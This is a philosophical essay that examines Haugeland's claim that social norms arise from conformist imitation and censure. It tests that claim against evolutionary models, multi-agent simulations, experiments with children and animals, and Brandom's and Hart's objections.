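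Haugeland's word "imitate" does not distinguish between copying any neighbor and favoring what is common. If his creatures merely copy any neighbor, they will pass on a mixture of behaviors without settling into a pattern, unless chance produces one in a small group. Otherwise, either a preference for common behavior or censure must produce the pattern.

He also left open how a conformist disposition could have evolved, and Henrich and Boyd's simulations suggest part of an answer. At the start, 99.99 percent of each population learned only by their own trials, while the rest had every other combination of tendencies to learn socially and to follow the majority. Conformity evolved to nearly full strength over a wide range of conditions, even though the environment occasionally changed so that behavior that had helped individuals survive no longer did. The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby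 had suggested that strong conformity would be harmful after such changes because it would keep the outdated behavior going. Conformity still reached about 80 percent of its maximum when the environment changed in 40 percent of generations, although at that rate individuals learned little from one another.

This explains a somewhat different disposition from the one Haugeland gives his creatures. In the simulations, conforming is advantageous because a behavior's popularity is evidence that it works. In a later paper, Henrich and Boyd distinguish this use of popularity from "normative conformity", which is conforming to avoid looking deviant. Haugeland's creatures conform whether or not the behavior works, and they attack those who don't conform.

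### The cost of censure

Censure is another source of stability. In *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992), Boyd and Richerson considered groups whose members punish anyone who breaks a norm and anyone who fails to punish a breach. Once nearly everyone does this, individuals do worse if they break the norm or let others break it. This reasoning applies whatever the norm requires. Henrich and Boyd's examples include wearing uncomfortable neckties, charging an entrenched enemy under fire, and eating the brains of dead relatives.

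The parenthesis in the title supports Haugeland's claim that his creatures' norms need not benefit them, but it assumes that individuals cannot opt out. If they can avoid the whole activity while losing little, they may abandon practices that leave everyone worse off, and punishment may be able to maintain only practices that people gain from. Haugeland described no life for his creatures outside the community, so they cannot opt out.

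Punishing also takes energy and risks injury, since a bitten neighbor may bite back. A creature that raises its own paw but never bites enjoys the same orderly community without that effort or risk. Over time non-biters should do better than biters, and the norm should collapse once too few biters remain. The creatures could bite the non-biters too, but those that left this to others would again have the advantage. Haugeland avoided this problem by making the disposition to censure innate. His creatures don't weigh the effort and risk, but natural selection would still favor those that bit less.

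In *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) cite laboratory and field data suggesting that people punish those who fail to cooperate, at some loss to themselves, even in one-shot interactions, where the punisher has no future dealings to protect.

Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, proposed that a little conformity is enough to keep punishment going. In their model, members of a group of N first choose whether to contribute to something that benefits everyone. At stage 1 they can punish those who didn't contribute, at stage 2 those who didn't punish at stage 1, and so on. Punishing costs φ and being punished costs ρ, which is larger. People who intend to contribute or to punish fail to do so with a small probability e. Afterwards they revise their habits, partly by copying whoever did best and partly by copying the majority. If p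 is the share with a given habit, it changes by

Δp = p(1−p)[(1−α)·b·(the habit's payoff advantage) + α(2p−1)]

Here α is the weight of conformity and b is a scaling factor that keeps the payoff term from exceeding the weight 1−α. Without the payoff term, this is the equation for conformist transmission, with α in place of D.

If nobody punishes, contributing always costs more than it returns, and conformity can sustain it only if α is greater than 1/2. Henrich and Boyd think this very unlikely, because a population with so much conformity could never take up a useful novelty. The case of punishment is different. When nearly everyone contributes, punishers have only occasional mistakes to punish, so they are barely worse off than their neighbors. The conformity needed to keep punishment going at the last stage, stage i, is approximately

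(eφ/ρ)·(Ne)^(i−1)

Suppose a group has fifty members, one intended act in a hundred goes wrong, and punishing someone harms the punisher half as much as the person punished. With a single stage of punishment, the strength of conformity, α, has to exceed only about 0.005. With two stages the threshold is 0.0025, and it halves with each further stage, so any amount of conformity above zero can sustain punishment at the last stage if there are enough stages. Punishment at the last stage then makes it worthwhile to punish at the stage before, and so on back to the original contribution.

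Extra stages help only if Ne is below 1, that is, if the group averages fewer than one mistake per round. In a group of two hundred with the same error rate, each further stage would need more conformity than the last. If contributing is a far greater burden than the punishments for not contributing, people will stop contributing even though everyone punishes them for it. A community in which nobody contributes and nobody punishes is also stable. The model therefore explains how a pattern enforced by punishment persists once it is common, but explains much less about how it became common.

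In one respect the model suits Haugeland's creatures better than the free riders it was built for. Nearly all of the creatures bite offenders. Because they have a general tendency to copy their neighbors and suppress variation, they would copy the biting too, and would bite a neighbor that let an offender pass. Haugeland did not discuss this case, but it would give his community the second stage of punishment without any further assumption.

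### Pointless rules

Many norms seem to serve no purpose. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) call a rule "silly" if it has no discernible direct effect on anyone's welfare, unlike important rules such as those against doing harm. They argue that silly rules help people tell whether their group enforces its rules. If thefts are rare, a villager may wait years to see whether her neighbors act against a thief, but she can see every morning whether they object when someone doesn't say hello.

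*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) reports that, in computer simulations, groups with silly rules were better at keeping up their numbers when something shook members' belief that others would enforce the important rules. This held provided that the silly rules took little effort to follow. A greeting that lasted all morning would take more time than the information it gave about enforcement was worth. The explanation does not carry over directly to Haugeland's creatures, which lack beliefs about one another, but it suggests how a norm that benefits nobody directly might still help a community to last.

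Raphael Köster and colleagues (2022) found another advantage in *Spurious Normativity Enhances Learning of Compliance and Enforcement Behavior in Artificial Agents*. Their agents were programs that learned through trial and reward to forage for berries in a simulated landscape. One kind of berry was poisonous, but the illness was delayed, so the agents had trouble connecting it with the berry. They learned to avoid the berry better when it was taboo and other agents punished them for eating it, because the punishment came sooner than the illness. When the experimenters added a second taboo, on a harmless berry, the agents did better still.

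The taboo on the harmless berry helped because it gave agents more practice at punishing, which they had to learn before others could learn from them to comply. The experiment shows that a community of learners can learn both to follow a norm and to enforce it without anyone stating it to them. But the experimenters chose which berries were taboo and rewarded agents for punishing offenders, so the norms did not arise among the agents in the way Haugeland described.

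For a norm to outlast its first followers, newcomers must also be able to pick it up. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) describes a learner that observed three experienced agents and acquired most of their norms within 300 steps. It sometimes also inferred norms that nobody was following, because the others happened to avoid certain situations. A visitor to the village could similarly conclude that buying bread after nine is forbidden. The learner had an advantage over Haugeland's creatures because it started with a stock of candidate rules to test, while they would have to learn the norms from their neighbors' bites.

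The models give Haugeland's claim about stability a good deal of support, provided that influence is limited in the right way and that the creatures either favor common behavior or keep up their censure. They do not show that anyone is bound by the resulting patterns. In the punishment models, censure only reduces a creature's payoff. Suppose that, instead of being bitten, every creature that failed to raise its paw in greeting was struck by hail that hurt exactly as much. The creatures would have the same reason to greet as before, but nobody would say that those struck by the hail had done anything wrong.

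## Do children and other animals imitate and enforce in this way?

The agents in these models imitate and punish because programmers gave them those tendencies or rewarded the agents for acquiring them. Experiments can show whether any real creature has both tendencies. Children are the obvious candidates because they pick up a community's ways quickly and with little instruction. But they learn to talk within a couple of years, and adults begin correcting them even earlier, so experiments with children can hardly show norms forming before language. Experiments with other animals can test this better.

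### Copying useless actions

In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) showed a puzzle box to 12 young chimpanzees and 16 children aged three and four. A demonstrator poked a stick into a hole in the top of the box, where it only hit a barrier. She then opened a door at the front and used the stick to pull out a reward. One version of the box was opaque, so a watcher could not see that the poking did nothing, and the other was transparent.

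Horner and Whiten measured what share of each participant's pokes went into the useless top hole. Among chimpanzees that began with the opaque box, the median was 59 percent, and it fell to 6 percent when they switched to the clear one. Chimpanzees that began with the clear box mostly ignored the top hole from the start. The children hardly distinguished between the boxes. Among those who began with the opaque box, the median was 71 percent with that box and 80 percent with the clear one.

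In a pilot study, children told the experimenter they thought the game was about copying her, so in the main experiment she told each child to do whatever seemed necessary to get the reward, a sticker, and left the room. A hidden camera recorded the children making the useless pokes anyway.

The comparison between the species is not quite even, because the demonstrator was human for both groups, and poking sticks into holes comes so naturally to chimpanzees that they may have learned only where to poke. But later research supports the same conclusion. According to *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, researchers have found *over-imitation*, the copying of actions that serve no visible purpose in the task, in children and adults of different cultures, but have found no evidence of it in chimpanzees, bonobos or orangutans. Haugeland's creatures need a tendency of this kind,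 because a creature that copied only what visibly worked would have no reason to pick up a greeting.

Psychologists disagree about why children copy useless actions. Some think that children automatically take whatever an adult does on purpose to be causally necessary. On this view, a child who pokes the top of the box is mistaken about how the box works, and norms have little to do with the copying. In 2011 Ben Kenward and two colleagues proposed instead that children learn the action as something one *should* do. Most of the five-year-olds they asked did not describe a useless action as necessary for reaching the goal, although most did describe a necessary action that way. These answers count against a mistaken causal belief, but they are also consistent with children assuming that the action had some purpose they didn't know.

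Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013) found that children who had watched an adult include a useless action often protested when a puppet skipped it. The psychologists took this to favor the normative explanation over causal confusion. Of all the findings on over-imitation, this one comes closest to Haugeland's description, because the same children copied an action and objected when the puppet left it out.

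But children do not copy everything. Keupp, Bancken and colleagues (2016), in *Rational over-imitation*, found that preschoolers consider material costs and copy useless actions selectively. Defenders of the causal explanation, by contrast, have reported that children persist even when copying is costly. According to *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation*, how closely children copy also depends on whether they are learning a skill or a convention. Yet *Social Learning in the Real-World* describes over-imitation by children and adults who did not know they were in an experiment and did not interact socially with the person they copied. A wish to please the demonstrator is unlikely to explain this, so over-imitation may well have more than one cause.

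The models of conformist transmission assumed a preference for what most people do. Evans (2018) tested this by varying how many demonstrators performed a useless action in front of children aged four to six. The children tended to copy the majority, except when the majority performed the useless action. In most experiments every demonstration includes such an action, but here some demonstrators left it out, which may have shown the children that it was unnecessary.

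Children also give up some of their own preferences to conform. In *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, children aged three and a half chose items to use at a pretend tea party, then heard another person endorse different ones. They switched more often if that person spoke of what the group always does than if she spoke of what she liked, and it made no difference whether she was an adult or a child. Still, they conformed only 28 percent of the time. That might be enough for Haugeland's account, since in Henrich and Boyd's models even weak conformity gradually moved a population toward one way of doing things.

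### Correcting other people

We can learn little about norms from conformity alone, because a child may conform only to avoid a scolding. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011), in *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, find it more puzzling that preschoolers scold others for breaches that do not affect them.

*The Sources of Normativity* (Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello, 2008) describes an experiment on this question. An adult showed each child a game called *daxing*, in which the player pushes a block across a board with a wooden bat until it drops into a gutter. She also tipped the board so that the block slid in by itself, and treated this as a mistake. After the child had taken a turn, a puppet named Max announced that he was going to dax and tipped the board. In the control condition, the adult had presented both actions neutrally,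 without naming a game, and Max said only that he was going to show the child something.

Twenty-four two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds each went through both conditions. The three-year-olds made openly normative protests, such as "It does not go like this!", significantly more often when tipping the board was a mistake. The two-year-olds did not, but when the psychologists also counted plain commands such as "Take the stick!", both age groups protested more at the mistake.

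In a second experiment, 24 three-year-olds learned a daxing game with building blocks, and then Max used the blocks to build. The children protested if he had said he would dax, but seldom did if he had said he would build. Leaving aside differences between individual children, his announcement accounted for about half of the variation in openly normative protest. The children's response to the same behavior depended on what Max had said he would do, which fits Haugeland's point that norms have an if-then structure.

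An adult had taught the children these games before Max appeared, so the experiments show that children enforce norms but not where the norms came from. Brandl, Esken and colleagues also question, in *Young children's protest* (2015), how much such protests can reveal about children's early understanding of norms. A child might object simply because Max has spoiled her game. This doubt matters less to Haugeland than to the psychologists, because his creatures need not understand anything when they bite a neighbor.

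Until recently, all the children in such experiments came from middle-class families in Europe and North America. Kanngiesser, Schäfer and colleagues, in *Children across societies enforce conventional norms but in culturally variable ways* (2022), tested 376 children aged five to eight in eight societies. Three groups lived in the cities of Leipzig, La Plata and Pune. The others lived in rural communities in Africa and South America, including the Haiǁom of Namibia, hunter-gatherers who had recently settled. Half the children learned from a video to sort blocks by shape and half by color, and each video presented its rule as the way to play the game. A child acting as observer then watched another child who had learned the same rule, and afterwards one who had learned the other rule.

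Observers intervened about three and a half times as often when the rules conflicted. The estimated rate rose in every society, though least clearly in Leipzig. The Haiǁom children had the highest estimated rate of intervention under conflicting rules, although the psychologists had expected them to show the smallest effect, and possibly none. Rural children used far more commands than appeals to a rule, while city children used the two about equally. All observers met the player with the same rule first, so some of the increase could reflect growing confidence, but that is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

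The children's sanctions were much milder than bites. Observers pointed, moved blocks and shook their heads, and seldom touched the other player. Only 20 of the 188 players switched to the observer's rule, although the observers' interventions predicted which ones did. The players had also learned a rule, and had just as much reason to think the observer was wrong.

### Norms that nobody has enforced

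Three-year-olds sometimes infer a norm that nobody has enforced. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (Schmidt, Butler and colleagues, 2016), a woman at a table rummaged in her bag, took out an object and a tool, and did something arbitrary with them. For example, she held a hooked branch flat and used it to drag the object toward herself. A puppet that had been asleep during this later got the same result by standing the branch on top of the object and pulling.

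The psychologists divided 48 children evenly among three versions of this scene. In one, the woman looked at the child, said "Look!" and acted deliberately. In another, she was a stranger who acted just as deliberately but paid the child no attention. In the third, the stranger did it by accident and said "Oops!" Each child saw four scenes and could protest at the puppet in each. On average, children protested 1.56 times after a demonstration, 1.13 times after a deliberate action by the stranger and 0.38 times after an accident.

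Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello had already found that three-year-olds could infer a norm without teaching or normative language, provided that the adult treated the action as familiar. The later team tried to remove this cue in a second experiment with another 48 children. The objects were junk, such as bark and crumpled paper, and the woman took them out of a trash bag. The averages fell to 0.94, 0.81 and 0.19, but children still protested more after deliberate actions than after accidents.

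Even after a demonstration, the children let most of the puppet's deviations pass, perhaps because some were too shy to intervene, as Schmidt and colleagues suggest. The psychologists also excluded the few children who had not corrected or helped the puppet during a warm-up, so their sample leaned slightly toward children willing to speak up. Excluding them does not explain why the remaining children distinguished deliberate actions from accidents.

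Three-year-olds even protest when a newcomer departs from a way of playing that they invented themselves, although five-year-olds protest more often. It makes little difference whether the children invented it alone or with others.

These results are a problem for Haugeland, who explains norms by censure. Nobody had punished anyone for using the branch the wrong way. If a child still assumes that there is a right way, then treating something as a norm need not be built up from punishment. She seems to censure people because she takes the action to be a norm.

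Haugeland can partly reply that he never claimed a creature must be bitten over a particular norm before it can enforce that norm. Conformism in general would lead a creature to use the branch as the woman did and to object when the puppet did otherwise. But a creature that merely copied movements would treat an accident like a deliberate action. Haugeland's chess players already react differently to a move and to an accidental nudge of a piece, so he could allow his creatures the same sensitivity. They would then be responding to what a neighbor meant to do, which is more than he seemed to assume at the start.

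Enforcement may also sustain what children infer. Suppose that sixteen children watch sixteen strangers and infer sixteen "right" ways to pull a piece of bark. Most of these will be gone by the next day. For one to become the community's way of pulling bark, the children must make one another conform to it, and younger children must later learn it from them. Children would infer possible norms, and imitation and censure would determine which ones last. By Haugeland's definition, a way of pulling bark that one child insists on for an afternoon is not a norm, because no community maintains it.

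Another possibility is that children learn to expect norms from being censured about other things. Three-year-olds have heard "not like that" about cups, shoes and spoons, and may assume that there is a right way to use branches too. The experiment excluded censure of one particular action, but it could not exclude the effects of censure earlier in the children's lives.

### Conformity and punishment in other animals

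Groups of chimpanzees can maintain different ways of doing the same thing without language. In 2005, Whiten, Horner and Frans de Waal taught one chimpanzee in each of two groups a different way of getting food from the same device. Each technique spread through its own group, and some chimpanzees that discovered the other technique still came to use the one common in their group. Horner, Whiten and colleagues (2006), in *Faithful replication of foraging techniques along cultural transmission chains*, found that chimpanzees can pass a technique faithfully from one animal to the next, as children can.

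Wild vervet monkeys also conform. In an experiment that Erica van de Waal and colleagues published in 2013, groups of vervets learned to avoid maize of one color because it tasted bitter. Months later, when neither color was bitter, infants ate the color their mothers preferred. Males that moved to a group with the opposite preference generally switched to the color that group preferred. These males may not have been trying to fit in, since a newcomer might reasonably take the residents' choice as evidence about which food is good.

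Daniel Haun and colleagues (2014) used a stricter test, asking whether an animal will give up a method that already works. Two-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans each learned one way to get a reward and then watched several members of their own species use another. The children switched about half the time, and the apes almost never did. Children switched more when the others were still present, which suggests that they wanted, at least in part, to fit in. Chimpanzees may be more willing to copy their companions while learning a task than after mastering it, which would help reconcile this result with the earlier one.

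There is less evidence of the censure that Haugeland described. Chimpanzees do punish one another. In an experiment that Katrin Riedl and colleagues published in 2012, dominant chimpanzees could deprive a thief of stolen food. They did so when the thief had robbed them, but not when it had robbed another chimpanzee, even a relative. This is evidence against *third-party punishment*, in which an individual punishes an offence that did not affect it.

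The main evidence that chimpanzees enforce norms comes from *policing*, in which a powerful chimpanzee breaks up a fight between others. But Michael Tomasello, who helped design many of the experiments with children, argues in *Differences in the Social Motivations and Emotions of Humans and Other Great Apes* that policing mainly benefits the chimpanzee that intervenes, which stands to suffer from the fight, and that apes show no signs of group-level norms.

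The philosopher Kristin Andrews and colleagues want to describe group-level patterns of behavior separately from the psychology behind them. Most researchers would say that a chimpanzee breaking up a fight is enforcing a norm only if something like human norm psychology produced its behavior. But as *Human and nonhuman norms* points out, researchers disagree about what human norm psychology consists of, so they cannot agree on whether a chimpanzee has something like it. Defining norms as whatever this psychology produces also presupposes an answer to where norms come from.

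Haugeland's definition likewise concerns the pattern, not the psychology, but it requires censure. Policing would count only if the dominant chimpanzee intervened because the fighters were behaving abnormally, and the vervets' preference would count only if the residents censured a male who ate the other maize. These studies show that animals copy and that animals punish, but not that they punish one another for being different. That agrees with what Haugeland assumed when he denied that an ape could misuse a stick.

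### Is there a special psychology for norms?

If humans are unusual in combining imitation with censure, they may have evolved a psychology for doing both. On the prevailing view, which the anthropologists Maciej Chudek and Joseph Henrich defended in 2011, people inherit mental and motivational mechanisms specialized for dealing with norms. Schmidt and colleagues similarly describe three-year-olds as having a "natural and proactive tendency" to infer what everyone ought to do from what someone does.

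The Oxford psychologist Cecilia Heyes rejects this view. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023), she divides normative behavior into compliance, enforcement and commentary. Monsó and Moore (2023), in *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals*, summarize her account of how it develops. On this account, people act in ways that win approval and avoid disapproval, and they respond well to behavior they like and badly to behavior they don't. They also comment on what is appropriate, and children learn from these comments to reason about what one ought to do. Heyes thinks the processes behind compliance and enforcement are genetically inherited but serve many purposes in many species, such as helping a rat learn which actions bring food. In her view, only the explicit reasoning is specific to norms, and people inherit it through culture.

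The experiments with children do not decide between these views. An inherited mechanism would explain why children enforce norms in all eight of Kanngiesser's societies, but so could learning from adults, who presumably correct their children in all eight. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* reports that children's helpful and generous behavior begins to differ more between societies at around seven to ten years of age. Culture clearly matters by then, but this is consistent with both views. It would help to know whether three-year-olds whose parents seldom correct them are less likely to protest at the puppet.

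In *Affect Is at the Heart of Norm Psychology*, Birch (2023) agrees with Heyes that culture is important for explicit reasoning but thinks she oversimplifies the rest of norm psychology. He considers emotion central to how people comply with and enforce norms. Taking offence at a newcomer's silence, for example, seems to involve more than a habit strengthened by past rewards.

Haugeland's position falls between the two, since his creatures' conformism is wired in but includes no mechanism for processing rules. If Heyes is right, creatures could instead learn to imitate and censure by more general means, as Köster's foraging agents learned to punish when the experimenters rewarded them for it. Haugeland could accept this only if the rewards did not depend on norms already in force. For example, if a youngster learns to bite because its elders approve of biting the right neighbors, the elders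 already treat some bites as correct.

In a commentary on Heyes, Westra and Evans raised a problem close to the one about regulism by asking what people comply with and enforce, if not rules. In her reply, *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company* (2023), Heyes agreed that compliance and enforcement take almost as many forms as human behavior, so a list of behaviors would not reveal what they have in common. Haugeland's answer, that censure needs no rule, requires that difference alone can provoke censure. Children's protests at the puppet with the branch are some evidence that it can, since the puppet got the same result as the woman had.

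## Does censure make deviation wrong, or only costly?

A child who protests at the puppet with the branch treats its way of pulling the bark as wrong. That doesn't settle whether it is wrong, because the normative attitude people take toward an action can differ from the action's normative status. Haugeland moved from attitude to status in a single sentence when he wrote that deviation is what one is "not supposed to" do, "and in that sense improper". Brandom objected to this step in the first chapter of *Making It Explicit*. In his view, creatures that bite their deviant neighbors make deviation painful, but this isn't enough to make it incorrect.

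Brandom accepted much of the rest of Haugeland's account. Hattiangadi (2003), in *Making it Implicit*, points out that Brandom built his own thought experiment on Haugeland's. He agreed that norms depend on attitudes, so that nothing would be correct or incorrect if nobody ever treated anything that way. He also agreed that these attitudes can be implicit in what creatures do, since the regress of rules would otherwise start again, and that sanctions can express them. In a 1997 reply to critics, he described early hominids who could not yet talk but treated one another's actions as incorrect by hitting the offender with sticks. He disagrees with Haugeland about whether a philosopher can derive norms from sanctions described purely as physical events, such as blows and pain.

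In one of Brandom's examples, people may enter a hut only if they show a leaf from the right kind of tree. Suppose the tree is an oak, the others beat anyone who goes in without a leaf, and nobody in the community can talk.

### A leaf from the rainy season

Brandom's main objection is that many different rules fit the same past behavior. It takes its name from gerrymandering, the practice of drawing oddly shaped electoral districts to get a desired result, because a politician can likewise draw many boundaries around the same voters.

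Suppose the community has guarded its hut through one long dry season. Forty people went in without an oak leaf, and the others beat them all. Two hundred showed an oak leaf and went in unharmed. Because it never rained, all two hundred leaves came off the tree in dry weather. Then the rains begin, and a woman arrives with a wet oak leaf.

She may enter if the norm is "show an oak leaf", but not if it is "show an oak leaf from the dry season". Both rules fit all 240 cases, so a complete list of everyone the community has beaten or let in doesn't determine how the community should treat her.

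If the norm consists only of past censure, it is neither true nor false that the woman may enter, so an observer who gathers more evidence has no further fact to discover. Whatever her neighbors do will add a case to the list, but it will be neither right nor wrong.

More years of observation would rule out some candidate rules but leave others. Once the community has accepted wet leaves for ten years, the record fits "show an oak leaf", but it also fits "show an oak leaf for the first ten years and a beech leaf after that". The second rule sounds absurd to people who sort leaves by species because of how they sort them, which the 240 cases don't record.

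Censure was supposed to separate norms from mere regularities. Brandom replied that punishing is also something people do, and that any finite run of punishments fits many patterns too. In a passage Hattiangadi quotes, he wrote that "there is no such thing as the regularity that is being reinforced".

### Do dispositions settle the question?

Haugeland can answer this because he held that conformism makes people's dispositions alike, rather than their individual acts. In the middle of the dry season, the guards may already be disposed to let in a person with a wet oak leaf. If so, the norm covers her case before she arrives, even though past censure does not.

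Brandom thought that dispositions could not settle the matter, using arguments familiar from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, published the same year as Haugeland's paper. Kripke imagined someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. But her past answers also fit a function he called "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 in every other case. Kripke asked what makes it true that she meant plus all along, and that 5 would be a mistake.

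Kripke argued that even if she was always disposed to answer 125, this doesn't settle what she meant, because her dispositions are finite and addition is not. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she had read them, so she isn't disposed to give any answer, yet they have a correct sum. She may also be disposed to make mistakes, for example by forgetting to carry. If whatever she is disposed to say counts as what she means, then a sum she reliably gets wrong isn't wrong, because she means some function other than addition.

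The point about finiteness is a weak objection in the case of the hut. The guards may have no settled reaction to half a leaf or to an oak seedling in a pot. Haugeland can accept that the norm doesn't cover these cases, just as there may be no answer to whether one should greet a man on the far side of a wide road. He can accept a gap in arithmetic less easily, because if the conformists he described in 1982 someday learn to count, their sums will have right answers far beyond anything they could be disposed to say or to censure.

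Mistakes are hard to account for even in the hut example. Suppose beech leaves look like oak leaves at dusk, and the guards let in people who show beech leaves then. The guards are therefore disposed to accept beech leaves at dusk. If their dispositions determine the norm, the norm must be "show an oak leaf by day, and an oak or beech leaf at dusk", and nobody has made a mistake.

A defender of dispositions will want to consider only how the guards react in good conditions, when the light is strong and they are wide awake. But he has to explain what makes those conditions good. If he chooses strong light because guards recognize oak leaves correctly in it, he has assumed that the norm is about oak leaves. Kripke made the same objection to asking what the woman would answer if she had a larger brain and a longer life. Nobody knows what such a person would say unless we stipulate that she would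 still be adding.

We may be able to choose the conditions without assuming the answer. Suppose a guard who accepted a beech leaf in the evening sees it again in the morning and chases its owner out of the hut, but guards never reverse a morning decision after seeing the leaf in the evening. The guards' own behavior then gives us a reason to choose daylight, and an observer could record that behavior without knowing the norm. This wouldn't help with errors that nobody is disposed to correct, and it doesn't solve the problem with arithmetic. Still, it suggests that Brandom dismissed the appeal to dispositions too quickly, as Hattiangadi also thinks.

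### Punishment and deserving it

Suppose gerrymandering were no problem and the norm were definitely about oak leaves. A man shows an oak leaf, and a guard with a grudge beats him anyway. A woman slips in without a leaf while the guards are asleep, and nobody ever finds out. If acting incorrectly consisted in being beaten, only the man would have acted incorrectly.

Brandom concluded that being incorrect is at best a matter of *deserving* punishment rather than receiving it, since people can punish those who don't deserve it and spare those who do. But an act deserves punishment only if it would be correct for others to punish it. This account therefore explains one norm by another, and Haugeland had hoped to start from creatures with no norms at all.

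Haugeland can deal with part of this. The sleeping guards were still disposed to beat an intruder, since they would have done so if awake. As for the guard with the grudge, nearly all his neighbors are disposed to leave people with oak leaves alone. He therefore deviates too when he beats someone carrying one, and since his neighbors suppress deviations, they will tend to beat him for it. Haugeland can thus separate normal from abnormal censure without mentioning desert, but not when nearly everyone shares the grudge. If the whole community beats a man for carrying his leaf in his left hand, then on this account he has behaved improperly, and a critic who calls the beating undeserved is appealing to something other than the community's dispositions.

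Adding another level of sanctions doesn't explain why punishment is deserved. If it did, a guard ought to beat an intruder whenever the others punish guards who don't. But the others can also punish the wrong guards, out of spite or by mistake, so the explanation works only if they *ought* to punish a lenient guard. That would depend on a third level, where still others punish those who fail to punish lenient guards, and so on without end. Henrich and Boyd's model of punishment had several such stages, each of which made the one before it more stable. However many stages a community has, the last contains only punishment that people carry out or are disposed to carry out, and nothing at that stage makes it deserved.

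### Hart on habits and rules

The Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had drawn a similar distinction in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He was arguing against the theory, which he traced to the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin, that laws are orders backed by threats from someone whom people habitually obey. On this theory, having an obligation means being likely to suffer if you disobey. Hart compared this with a gunman who tells a bank clerk to hand over the money. We might say afterwards that the clerk *was obliged* to hand it over, but not that he *had an obligation* to. A man can also have an obligation to report for military service even if he has fled the country and has no chance of being caught.

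Hart asked how a social rule differs from a shared habit. A group may be in the habit of going to the cinema on Saturday nights, and its men may take off their hats in church. People criticize a man who keeps his hat on, but not a member who stays home on Saturday. Haugeland distinguished norms from mere regularities in much the same way.

But Hart thought that a rule required more than criticism. When a group has a rule, its members also treat deviation as a good reason for the criticism, and the person criticized usually agrees that it is justified, except for a few hardened offenders. At least some members must also take what Hart called the internal point of view, using the rule as a standard for their own conduct as well as other people's. He illustrated this by contrasting drivers with an observer who has watched a traffic light long enough to predict that cars will probably stop when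 it turns red. The observer sees the red light as a sign that people will stop, as clouds are a sign of rain, while the drivers see it as a signal to stop.

Haugeland's creatures don't have thoughts, so they can't regard anything as justified in the full sense, but they might have simple behavioral counterparts of that attitude. A creature that missed a greeting might accept a bite for it but bite back when a neighbor attacked it for no such reason, and bystanders might side with the victim only in the second case. Haugeland also allowed that a conformist can censure its own failures, which comes fairly close to applying a standard to oneself. These reactions are compatible with his account, but they don't follow from imitation and censure alone.

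Hart's test is still weaker than what Brandom wanted. It requires only that people believe their criticism is justified, and they can be wrong. A community that thinks left-handed people deserve a beating has a social rule on Hart's account, but it doesn't follow that they deserve one.

### Who counts as a member?

Brandom raised another difficulty for theories that define correctness by what a community accepts. He found such theories in Kripke and in the British philosopher Crispin Wright. On these theories, roughly, a person uses a word correctly if the rest of the community agrees, or would agree, with the use.

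He complained that philosophers who speak of a community's verdict treat it as one large person, when only its individual members approve or disapprove of anything. These philosophers also have to say whose approval matters. If the members are all the people who live in a certain valley, it isn't clear why a newborn's reaction should count and a visiting trader's should not. If they are the people who behave alike, anyone who deviates has left the community, so no member can break its norms. Defining the members as those whom the norms bind seems more natural, but it uses the idea of being bound by a norm, which the theory was meant to explain.

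Brandom's complaint about the community's verdict was not aimed at Haugeland and doesn't apply to him, because his creatures censure one another individually rather than through an act of the whole community. Haugeland described each normal conformist as both a unit of accountability and a "censorious guardian of the tradition".

Haugeland can also explain who belongs to a community without saying that its members are bound by its norms. As with the hives, the members are the creatures that copy and censure one another and adjust as a result, which an observer could establish by watching. A village dog that learns to keep out of the hut after a beating would not be a member, because it never censures anyone. A trader who visits twice a year, copies a little and occasionally objects to something would be a borderline case. Communities defined this way have blurred edges, as herds do, and Haugeland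 can accept that.

The difficulty returns if membership is supposed to determine who is subject to a norm. If a stranger who knows nothing about leaves walks into the hut and the guards beat him, has he broken their norm, or did it never apply to him? In Haugeland's sense, it applies to him if the guards beat everyone who enters without a leaf, wherever they come from. It may seem unfair that a norm can bind someone merely because the people who maintain it are able to hit him, but Haugeland's definition gives no basis for calling this fair or unfair.

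### Is de facto force enough?

Haugeland could reply that he claimed only de facto force, and that by "improper" he meant only what the creatures suppress. An anthropologist may report that eating with the left hand is improper in some village without endorsing the custom or thinking that anyone who breaks it deserves censure. If Haugeland uses the word the same way, Brandom has criticized him for failing to prove something he didn't claim.

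This explanation works well for unwritten chess. Only the players' practice of slapping the novice's hand seems able to make her king's move illegal, since there is no rulebook and nothing about the piece itself limits how it may move. The explanation may also work for greetings.

The reply is less convincing for language, which Haugeland wanted to explain in the same way. A sailor who calls a distant cloud an iceberg has made a mistake because the thing is a cloud. Whether his shipmates' mockery is appropriate depends on what the thing is, so the correctness of his remark does not seem to consist in how they react. Gerrymandering also matters more here. A greeting norm can leave some cases open and still be a norm, but if censure never settles whether "iceberg" applies to icebergs or only to icebergs that someone has already seen, the word isn't about anything in particular. Haugeland's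 account of language needs de facto force to be enough to give words their reference, and Brandom's arguments target this larger claim.

### Barred from the festival

Brandom's alternative begins with a community that punishes a man for entering the hut by taking away his right to attend its weekly festival, instead of beating him. A beating is a physical event that one can describe without mentioning norms, whereas losing this right is a change in the man's normative status. He has lost the right even if he sneaks in. Joseph Heath calls such sanctions *internal*, because they change what a person may do within the system of norms, and he calls blows and rewards *external*.

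This fits many ordinary penalties. A referee who sends off a footballer does not physically hurt him, and a court that suspends a driver's license does not take away her car or her ability to drive. These penalties burden people only because others recognize that they may no longer play or drive.

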